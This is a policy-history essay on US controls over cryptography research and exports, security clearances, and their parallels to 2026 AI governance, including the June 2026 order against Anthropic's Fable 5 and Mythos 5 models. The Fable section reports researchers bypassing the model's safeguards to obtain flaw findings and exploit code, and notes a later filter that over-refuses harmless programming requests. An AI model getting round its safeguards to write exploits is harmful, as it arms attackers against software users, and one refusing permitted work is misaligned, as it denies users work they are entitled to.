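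According to the committee, private inventors had to choose between publishing without a patent and applying for one at the risk of losing control of their idea. The Act was a poor way to control university research because academics who cared more about publication than royalties could skip the patent or publish before they applied.

Grants affected more academics. In May 1977 two NSA representatives visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much of the country's basic research. An NSF official agreed to send the NSA cryptography proposals for comment, but warned that the foundation would not accept an unexplained recommendation against funding. The NSA had already missed its best opportunity. According to the agency's own history, the proposal for the grant Rivest later used to develop RSA was so general that reviewers "did not spot the threat".

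In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA thought that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men ask it for funding instead. Adleman protested because he feared the agency would then classify his work. The NSF funded him in December, on the condition that he report any result that might need classification and delay publishing it for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT, Rivest's employer, already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. It objected to the wording of the condition and negotiated milder terms before Rivest received his grant in September 1981.

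The NSA could not stop either researcher because a second agency was willing to pay. It may have had more success with the Office of Naval Research, another major funder, which promised Inman that it would coordinate grants with the NSA, according to the NSA's history. Funders rarely have to explain a rejection, so nobody can say how many projects the promise affected.

### Voluntary prepublication review

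Inman had gone to California to ask the researchers why they cared so much about ciphers. They told him that commercial computers would need protection and that the government wasn't going to provide it. He came back convinced that the need was real, but still worried that foreign governments would adopt ciphers the NSA couldn't read.

A panel inside the agency gave him three options: do nothing, seek a new law or look for voluntary cooperation. He apparently first tried for a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The NSA's history describes the bill as "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted to free American trade from military restrictions and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom.

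The remaining option was cooperation. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF funding. Its members were university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. The group considered requiring authors to submit every paper on cryptography to the NSA. It rejected the idea, partly because none of its members had sought a clearance to see secret evidence and so could not judge how great the need for secrecy was.

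In 1981 the Public Cryptography Study Group recommended a system in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return the papers promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals could decline to take part, or ignore what the agency and the committee advised.

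Davida, whose invention had been under a secrecy order three years earlier, was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge useful for breaking real systems. He also expected the voluntary scheme to become a step towards a compulsory one, and thought the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

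The scheme never became compulsory. By Wallerstein's count, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers by 1982 and raised security concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so many researchers were evidently cooperating. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" result could reach a journal's reviewers before NSA staff had read it, and that the risk would grow as companies hired more cryptographers. The system lasted about a decade and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

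These figures don't show how much the review protected, since authors with a dangerous result could have chosen not to submit it. But the harm Inman had feared in the 1970s was slow to come. He recalled that when strong encryption became available, hardly anyone outside governments wanted it. Hellman noted that those who did use it often made mistakes that codebreakers could exploit. By 2014 Inman had changed his priorities and said he would now ask how quickly the researchers could get good protection to companies. He cited the theft of the F-35's designs as an example of the damage weak commercial security can do.

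### The 1982 report and the 1985 directive

By 1982 the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was collecting American technology through open science. That August the Defense Department's objections led authors to withdraw about 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego. The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, to study the problem. Some panel members, unlike the members of the cryptography group, had security clearances and received secret briefings.

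The panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of Western technology but found that very little of it came through universities and open publication. The panel thought the United States would gain more by staying ahead in research than by hiding it. It recommended that universities work without restrictions unless the government classified a project, with a narrow exception for fields that met four conditions. The field had to be moving quickly from theory to use, have direct military applications and offer the Soviet Union a significant benefit soon. The United States also had to be the only source, or share the knowledge only with countries that guarded it equally well. In such fields, a funding agency could ask to see papers before publication, but the university would keep the right to publish.

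Wallerstein, who worked for the panel, doubted that the review of cryptography papers would work in many other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another. Papers that caused problems were rare, and the NSA understood the subject well enough to recognise them.

In September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which largely adopted the panel's main principle. Under the directive, the products of federally funded fundamental research would stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the government would have to classify the research. Agencies could not restrict unclassified research unless a statute allowed it, which left export law and secrecy orders in place. Later administrations reaffirmed the directive.

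Reagan's directive defines fundamental research as work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, unlike proprietary research. That definition would cover a university team's study of how language models learn, but not a lab's secret training method. The best-known American commitment to open science therefore offers little protection to the companies that now lead in AI. It does not restrict them either, so they can still keep their methods secret.

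### The elliptic-curve seeds

Researchers remained suspicious of the NSA's contributions to public standards long after DES. In 2000 NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b used in a newer kind of public-key cryptography. To show that nobody had picked b for a hidden weakness, the standard gave a "seed" for each curve, a long number that anyone could put through a fixed scrambling function to get the value that determines b. But Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the seeds came from the NSA "with no explanation or justification". Someone who knew of a rare weakness could have tried different seeds until one produced a weak curve.

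There was some reason to worry, because documents leaked in 2013 described an NSA effort to put vulnerabilities into commercial encryption and referred to a random number generator that NIST had made a standard in 2006. In the usual, more innocent story about the curves, Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made the seeds from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgot the exact words.

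In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic, using the company's Claude model, found that the seeds had come from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this with his own program. The seed for P-256, one of the standard's main curves, comes from a clock reading of 01:52:34 Universal Time on 16 August 1997.

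Two cryptographers had described a way to plant a weak curve that required choosing from about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA had been free to pick any of those seconds, and any of the first sixteen suitable curves that each one produced, it would have had only about a billion choices, or 2³⁰. Valsorda concludes that this rules out the proposed method. He could not explain why the NSA passed over roughly half of the seeds that seem to have met its criteria, but counting sixteen curves for each second allows generously for that.

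Most specialists had already trusted the curves. In 2015 the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a weakness that outsiders had missed for more than fifteen years. The history of differential cryptanalysis weakens that argument, although far more outsiders were looking by 2015. A short note in 2000 about the clock would have settled the question. As with DES, a harmless decision looked suspicious because the NSA had not explained it, but this time there is no sign that an explanation would have revealed anything secret.

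### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

Anthropic had also been using its models to look for flaws in ciphers, and at first it published what it found. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that succeeded DES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

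On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that AI companies had told it of findings that affected the security of some cryptography "currently in use". Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the dates of the discoveries. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected.

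Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, had by then confirmed the central claim. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He had learned of it from the American side through classified channels and referred questions about its origin to the NSA. The codebreaking alliance evidently passed on this warning even though Washington had tried in September to delay British testing of new models. Whitehouse thought only states were likely to exploit the weakness. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* quotes him as saying that it fell broadly within the scenarios his agency had been considering. The centre kept its timetable for replacing the old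 encryption.

The NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report relayed by Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Google had described similar but lesser progress, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every lab paused. The joint statement defends continued testing, arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

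Nobody has reported a legal order behind the request, so it was formally as voluntary as the 1981 review. But refusing would be riskier for a lab than it was for a professor. Adleman could turn down the NSA's money and take the NSF's. A lab needs the government's goodwill each time it releases a model, and in June the Commerce Department had shown that it could cut off foreign access to one. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's hidden scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime". The professors also had published terms, with a promise of explanations and a committee to hear appeals, while no such terms are public for the labs.

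Expertise has also shifted toward the companies. In 1981 the NSA probably knew more about ciphers than almost any author whose paper it read. It can still judge a new attack, and VandeHei considers it the only federal agency capable of testing the best models for dangerous abilities. But the companies now have models that can find attacks the NSA may not know about, and it depends on the companies to report them. The agency may already have known of these weaknesses, as GCHQ knew of public-key cryptography. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which suggests it had not, although an agency with a secret lead would be unlikely to announce it.

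The conditions that Wallerstein thought made review workable in 1982 still hold for this narrow kind of research. Only a few American labs are known to have made such findings, serious ones are presumably rare, and the NSA can understand them. A written version of the 1981 terms, with a deadline and an appeals committee whose members hold clearances, would therefore suit attacks on ciphers in use much better than it would suit AI research in general, which produces far more papers than any agency could read. But it would not bind foreign labs. The lead would probably last a few years at most, and perhaps only months if other labs have similar models, so the main use of secrecy is to give banks, governments and software companies time to replace the encryption.

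## Encryption export controls, 1991 to 2000, and the 2026 order against Anthropic

The NSA's review of academic papers was voluntary, but the government's export rule for products was compulsory. The arms trade regulations that Joseph Meyer had cited in 1977 required a State Department licence to export anything on the US Munitions List, which included ciphers along with tanks and missiles. Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, points out that hardly anyone noticed this while ciphers had few users outside the military. Then companies began putting encryption into office software, e-mail programs and web browsers. The rule covered those too, so Americans could send encrypted messages abroad without a licence but needed one to export the software for reading them.

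In 1982 a Defense Department official explained export control policy to Congress: "We do not want to kill the goose that lays the golden eggs." He only wanted to keep the technology out of the wrong hands. But the design of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) was public, so foreign companies could build it into their products without importing anything from the United States.

### The 40-bit limit

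By the early 1990s the government refused most applications to export software with keys longer than 40 bits, though it was more lenient with products that protected financial data. A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. Someone who tries them one by one will find the right one after about 550 billion attempts on average.

In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 idle university computers to try 100 billion keys an hour. He found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The table shows how long the same computers would need, on average, to find a key.

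| Key length | Possible keys | Average search at 100 billion keys an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 5.5 hours |
| 56 bits (DES) | 72 quadrillion | 41 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2 × 10²³ years |

The limit also affected Americans. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how large companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Lotus made separate versions of their products for foreign markets. Many other companies could not afford to, so their American customers got the weak version too.

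The rules treated the same source code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department allowed the book to be exported but ruled that a floppy disk containing the same code was a defence article. Karn sued, and in 1996 a judge in Washington dismissed the case.

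### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

In 1991 programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that used public-key cryptography to encrypt files and e-mail. He hurried to finish it because Senator Joe Biden had put language into a draft anti-terrorism bill urging communications companies to ensure that the government could obtain the plain text of messages. PGP was posted only on American internet sites, but people abroad could download it, and it soon spread around the world.

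US Customs opened a formal investigation in 1993. To convict Zimmermann of illegal export, prosecutors would probably have had to show that posting a program on an American site amounted to sending it abroad. That argument would have made it risky for anyone to publish encryption software online, even if it was intended only for other Americans. The government dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. The following year PGP's developers used the distinction that had frustrated Karn to export the source code legally as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer.

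Officials worried less about PGP than the investigation suggests. Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people from both sides of the dispute for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, and several remembered the program as far too hard for ordinary people to use. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, said the agency expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. It was more concerned about large companies, whose products would give good encryption to millions of people who had never asked for it.

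### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, a government-designed chip called Clipper that would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the police listen with legal authorisation. Use of the chip was voluntary, though the government planned to buy large numbers of Clipper phones, hoping that other buyers would adopt them too.

Each chip had its own permanent key. The government kept a copy in two parts, one at NIST and the other at the Treasury, and neither part was any use alone. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key for that conversation. The chip then sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the temporary key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police who had tapped the line could get both parts of the permanent key, use them to recover the temporary one and decrypt the call.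 This arrangement is known as key escrow.

The cipher itself, Skipjack, was strong. The NSA kept the design secret but let a panel of outside experts examine it. Skipjack's key was 80 bits long, 24 bits longer than the DES key, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. The panel assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months, so it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, before breaking Skipjack cost as little as breaking DES did in 1993.

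Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found a weakness in the Clipper chip's escrow system in 1994. A receiving chip would decrypt a message only if its access field, which was meant to let the government recover the key, passed a 16-bit check. A random field had one chance in 65,536 of passing. Blaze showed that a user could generate random fields until one worked, which took about 42 minutes on average with the equipment he tested. Skipjack still fully encrypted the user's messages, but the government could not use the field to decrypt them. The delay made the method impractical for phone calls but not for e-mail or stored files.

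Clipper was in trouble before Blaze's discovery, which Kehl and colleagues call the "final death blow". Only two of the 320 public comments NIST received had been favourable, and in a poll taken before Blaze published, 80% of Americans opposed the chip. Foreign customers also had little reason to buy a phone whose keys the American government held. Blaze's discovery was embarrassing, but a longer check would have made the trick much harder.

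The administration then tried to get companies to adopt key escrow in software, using export licences as an incentive. From October 1996, a company could export 56-bit encryption if it promised to develop products with recoverable keys. Licences lasted six months, and a company could lose its licence if it made no progress. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to work on recoverable keys. But the European Commission rejected key escrow in 1997, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it, so the administration had no prospect of an international system.

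### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the export rules restricted ciphers but not hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint so that a recipient can check whether anyone has altered it. He wrote a short program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into a cipher. After failing for several years to get permission to publish it, he sued the State Department in February 1995, with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

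Bernstein's lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects source code because scientists use it to explain ideas to one another. They said that requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, like the injunction against *The Progressive* in 1979. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed. She objected in particular that officials had no deadline for deciding and that no court could review their decisions. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. Patel found the new rules unconstitutional too, but the government won a stay while it appealed.

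A federal appeals court upheld her ruling by two votes to one in May 1999. It then withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case with more judges, but never decided it because the government changed the rules. People who cite Bernstein today often leave this out. The Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won’t Respect Freedom of Speech*, for example, argues that the government cannot control AI models because they are code and the appeals court affirmed that code is speech. Even before withdrawing the opinion, the court had said it was not treating all software as expression.

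### Why the government gave way

In September 1999 the White House announced that it would lift nearly all restrictions on exporting ordinary commercial encryption, whatever the key length. The new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies still had to submit products for a one-time review, and they still could not export to a few countries under sanctions. Programmers could post publicly available source code online if they notified the government.

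Foreign encryption products had undermined the old policy for years. In June 1993 an American software industry association counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES, which American companies generally could not export. By 1998 a presidential advisory committee had found American companies arranging for foreign partners to add the encryption to their software. But the government kept the policy for six years after the association's count, so foreign supply alone cannot explain when the policy changed.

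Jarvis and Martin conclude that industry's fear of losing foreign markets decided the fate of key escrow. A 1998 study projected losses from the export controls of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, a range so wide that it was clearly a guess. Baker recalled that nobody examined the claim closely. He thought escrow might have been acceptable abroad if each country had held its own keys, but "nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies". Microsoft and its allies had money, good lobbyists and a booming industry that no president wanted to harm.

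Former officials disagree about how much the court rulings influenced policy. Richard George, a senior technical official at the NSA, said the rulings and public anger about privacy were the main reasons for the retreat from key escrow. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House's committee on encryption, said the policy papers sent to the President never mentioned the cases as relevant. The appeals ruling came only four months before the 1999 announcement, so it may have mattered more to the export rules than to escrow.

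Expert opinion about security was also changing. In 1996 a National Research Council committee reported to Congress that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and recommended relaxing export controls gradually. Businesses were moving their records and payments onto networks, where weak encryption exposed them to criminals and foreign spies. This gave officials a national security reason to relax the controls, as industry wanted. On balance, industry pressure seems to best explain why the controls were relaxed, with foreign products making industry's warnings believable and the courts making delay riskier.

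The government had a better case than its defeat suggests. Its export controls could be useful without keeping strong encryption from every foreigner, as long as most people kept using products with weak encryption or none. Netscape brought encrypted connections to the web in late 1994, and most users abroad had only the weaker 40-bit version until 2000, a delay of about five years in one of the most important products. The value of the intelligence gained is still secret. Cost and indifference were probably larger obstacles to encryption than the law, since it continued to spread slowly after the controls ended and reached half of the pages loaded in the Firefox browser only around the beginning of 2017.

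The harm is also hard to measure. Kehl and colleagues credit strong encryption with making online banking and much else possible, but Bernstein, on the cr.yp.to blog (2024), points out that internet commerce was already booming before the government relaxed the rules. The weak ciphers outlasted the policy. In 2015, researchers found that many web servers still accepted them and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

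### The order of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department still runs the export rules that began covering commercial encryption in 1996, and in June 2026 it used them against two AI models.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the findings.

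At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

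Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter cited national security without specifying the concern. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller explanation from David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable, and that officials imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws.

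The available technical evidence favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the research at Anthropic's request. She judged in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that it showed the ordinary work of finding and fixing flaws, which defenders need a model to do.

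Some observers suspected that retaliation was another motive for the June order. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable abilities, though none of this proves retaliation. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the argument that if officials believed foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, they could stop access at once and settle the technical dispute afterwards. That would justify a pause of a few days better than a ban with no published conditions for ending it.

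On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. For several days, selected American organisations could therefore use Mythos 5 while the public could not use the other model, which had more safeguards. This made some sense, since the government knew who the partners were.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable became available again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also causes more refusals of harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power to test them.

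### Whether using a model counts as an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers that Lutnick's letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick's letter applied to foreigners of every nationality, whereas such private letters have often dealt with sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

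The larger difficulty is that nothing clearly leaves the country when a foreigner uses Fable, since the weights stay on the provider's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely is not an export if the provider hands over no code or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

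The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would be enough to make access an export. Under the rules, giving a compiled program to a foreigner inside the United States is not an export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code. Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible, because some answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers.

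On 18 June, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House asked Lutnick what evidence he had and whether freely available models could do the same things (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the order a week later.

### Do the 1990s show that such controls fail?

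Many critics of the order compared it to the earlier encryption controls. EFF linked the order to its own fight for Bernstein. LMG Security (2026), a security company, concluded that a ban moves a capability elsewhere without eliminating it, because the model, "like the math before it, is already global". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues more cautiously that restrictions will not fully prevent valuable technology from spreading.

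The comparison is weakest for a model that a company runs on its own servers. Zimmermann could not have recalled PGP once it was online, but Anthropic took Fable away from users worldwide within hours. The order stopped all foreign use of that model. Its main technical failing was that it stopped Americans from using it too, much as the 40-bit limit had left many of them with weak software.

Stolen or openly released weights are more like PGP. An export rule might still deter companies from publishing weights, but it could not recall copies already abroad. The June order did not make Anthropic's weights harder to steal.

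Foreign supply is less of a problem for AI controls than it was for encryption controls, at least for the best models. A few good programmers could write a cipher program from published papers, but a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have come close to the best closed models on some hacking tests, though the closed models keep an advantage in the hardest work. If Anthropic's tests are right, the government targeted an ability that foreigners could already get from Kimi. Moussouris wrote in July that the cut-off had inconvenienced Chinese developers, who train partly on the answers of American models, but had not slowed them down. The 18-day ban was too short to show what a longer one would do.

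Export controls can delay the spread of a technology, as they did in the 1990s by about five years in the case of browser encryption. In AI, a delay of even a few months could be valuable if defenders used it to repair software before attackers had equally good models. The June order wasted some of that time by cutting off defenders as well, until the exemption of 26 June restored access for some of them. A control that gave access to vetted defenders first and others later would be more likely to work.

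AI companies can make only limited use of the Bernstein case in court. It concerned a scientist who wanted to publish code that other people could read, whereas Anthropic was selling access to a model whose code and weights it keeps secret. A researcher forbidden to publish a paper or training code would have a much stronger claim.

Patel's complaints about procedure apply more directly. She objected to a licensing system with no deadlines or court review, and Lutnick's letter set no standard for Anthropic to meet and no date for a decision. In 1994 EFF co-founder John Gilmore observed that the government gained from keeping the line between legal and illegal exports "fuzzy", because people who could legally export were afraid to try. AI companies have the same reason for caution now, since the department withdrew its order without saying when it might issue another.

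## Security rules for private defence contractors

The export order of June 2026 did nothing to protect Anthropic's models from theft. American companies that build missiles and spy satellites accept government security rules meant to prevent theft in exchange for classified work. They stay private, with their own shareholders and managers, as the Manhattan Project's contractors did. This arrangement is an obvious model for a government that wants AI labs better protected without taking them over.

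### How a company gets cleared

Both the company and the employees who will see secrets need a clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, handles most cases. A company cannot apply for its own clearance. For example, if a start-up makes a sensor that a large contractor wants for a secret satellite, the contractor or the agency buying the satellite must sponsor the start-up and show that it needs classified information to do the job.

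DCSA's *FCL and FOCI Briefing* (2025) lists eleven requirements for the company. For instance, it must be organised and located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. It also signs a security agreement with the Defense Department and appoints a security officer. Its key managers need clearances too. According to *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, a guide on a job site for cleared workers, DCSA decides on the company and its managers separately, but nobody gets access until it has made both decisions.

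The start-up must also disclose its foreign investors and other foreign ties on the SF-328 form. Under the rules in DCSA's *Mitigation Process*, a company is ineligible if foreigners could dominate its management in a way that might harm its classified work. It can often solve the problem by limiting a foreign owner's influence, for example by having cleared American citizens vote the owner's shares. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide, warns that negotiating such an arrangement takes extra time and suggests that founders who may later want classified work consider limiting foreign investment from the start.

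If the start-up wants to keep classified papers on its own premises, the government must approve the storage. The government must also approve any computer network before the company puts classified information on it. A company can avoid both steps if its staff see classified information only at a customer's site. Once the company has its clearance, DCSA reviews its security, and the company must report changes in its ownership or key managers, as the law firm PilieroMazza explains.

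DCSA does not publish a processing time. Its schedule sets a day-45 deadline for the managers' applications and fingerprints but no deadline for the agency's decision. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 company applications a year and, as of December 2025, was returning 67% of them as incomplete. Tschirhart and Stockton write in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that the background check on a single person can take months or even years.

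### Greene v. McElroy and the rules that followed

In the programme's early years, these contracts gave the military great power over people it did not employ. In 1951 the Engineering and Research Corporation (ERCO), which made equipment for the Navy, agreed to bar from its military work anyone the military named on security grounds.

William Greene joined ERCO in 1937 as a junior engineer and rose to general manager. The company credited him with an electronic flight simulator and a rocket launcher that the Navy used for years. In late 1951 a military board revoked his clearances because he had associated with Communists and visited the Russian Embassy in the 1940s. Greene appealed. He told a second board that the Communists were friends of his former wife and that he had gone to embassies to sell ERCO's products. The government called no witnesses. The board relied on confidential reports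 that Greene could not read, and it had apparently never questioned their sources, but it cleared him for work up to the Secret level.

In April 1953 the Secretary of the Navy overrode that decision without a hearing and told ERCO to bar Greene from its Navy work. ERCO had no other job for someone in his position and dismissed him, and he could not find other work as an aeronautical engineer.

In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Greene, holding that the Defense Department could not take away a person's profession on the word of unidentified accusers when neither the President nor Congress had explicitly authorised such a procedure. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution would allow the procedure with that authorisation.

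President Eisenhower issued new rules less than eight months later. *Executive Order 10865* (1960) gives a worker facing refusal written reasons, a chance to reply, a hearing with a lawyer and a decision on each allegation. The worker can also cross-examine hostile witnesses, with important exceptions. The government can withhold the name of a confidential intelligence informant, but then only the department head can make the final decision against the worker. The department head can also skip the procedure if it would endanger national security. Greene would have had a fairer hearing under this order, but he might still not have met his accusers.

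By 1984 the Pentagon was running the system for eighteen other departments and agencies, though CIA contracts could fall outside it. In January 1993, President George H. W. Bush's *Executive Order 12829* created a single National Industrial Security Program, partly to remove "redundant, overlapping, or unnecessary requirements". Under the order, the Secretary of Defense inspects contractors for most of the government, but the energy and intelligence agencies keep authority over their own kinds of secrets. The order left the hearing rights of 1960 in place.

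### Christopher Boyce and the black vault

In July 1974 Christopher Boyce took a job as a clerk at TRW, a company in Redondo Beach, California, that worked on CIA satellites. He was 21, had dropped out of college, and earned about $140 a week. The TRW security manager who hired him was a friend of his father, a former FBI agent. By December Boyce had a Top Secret clearance and a job in the "black vault", the room where TRW exchanged encrypted messages with the CIA.

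In a statement to a Senate subcommittee in April 1985, reprinted in *Senate Testimony* (1985), Boyce said that as far as he knew, the investigators who checked his background had spoken to his parents' friends but to none of his own. He said his friends could have told them that he used drugs and regarded the CIA as an enemy. One of those friends, Andrew Daulton Lee, already had a long record of drug charges. From March 1975 to December 1976 Boyce removed or photographed secret documents, and Lee sold them to Soviet intelligence officers in Mexico City.

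Boyce had little trouble getting the documents out. The vault's staff often went out to buy alcohol for colleagues around the building and brought it back in a satchel meant for classified material, so he carried documents out in the same satchel. He returned one thick bundle under a layer of soil in a plant pot, which he got a security guard to carry in. He could enter the vault at any hour if he had an excuse, such as a forgotten tennis racket. The staff mixed cocktails in the blender meant for destroying used code cards, and his supervisor once got in and out of the building with a badge showing a monkey's face.

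About eight people had clearance for the vault, and its secrecy shielded them from supervision. The guards who logged Boyce's visits were not allowed inside. The staff had a locksmith change the combination so that their own supervisors could not walk in, and the guards warned them when the security manager was coming. Boyce remembered only two government inspections. Before one of them, he opened sealed packets of code cards for future months, photographed the cards and resealed the plastic with glue or an iron, but he put one set back upside down. The inspector noticed and looked puzzled, but complained about a minor missing item instead.

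Boyce had reason to blame TRW for his crime, so he may have exaggerated some of this. But he had been consistent about the drinking. *Boyce/Lee Case*, a press report kept in the CIA's files, reports that he testified at his trial that people regularly brought liquor into the code room. Time's *Why the Ship of State Leaks* reported that the scandal forced TRW to tighten its security.

The authorities caught Boyce by luck when Mexican police arrested Lee for acting suspiciously outside the Soviet embassy, found classified material on him and learned Boyce's name. Boyce had already left TRW, and his Soviet contacts wanted him to finish college and then get a sensitive government job. In 1977, a court sentenced Boyce to 40 years in prison and Lee to life.

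### Too few inspectors

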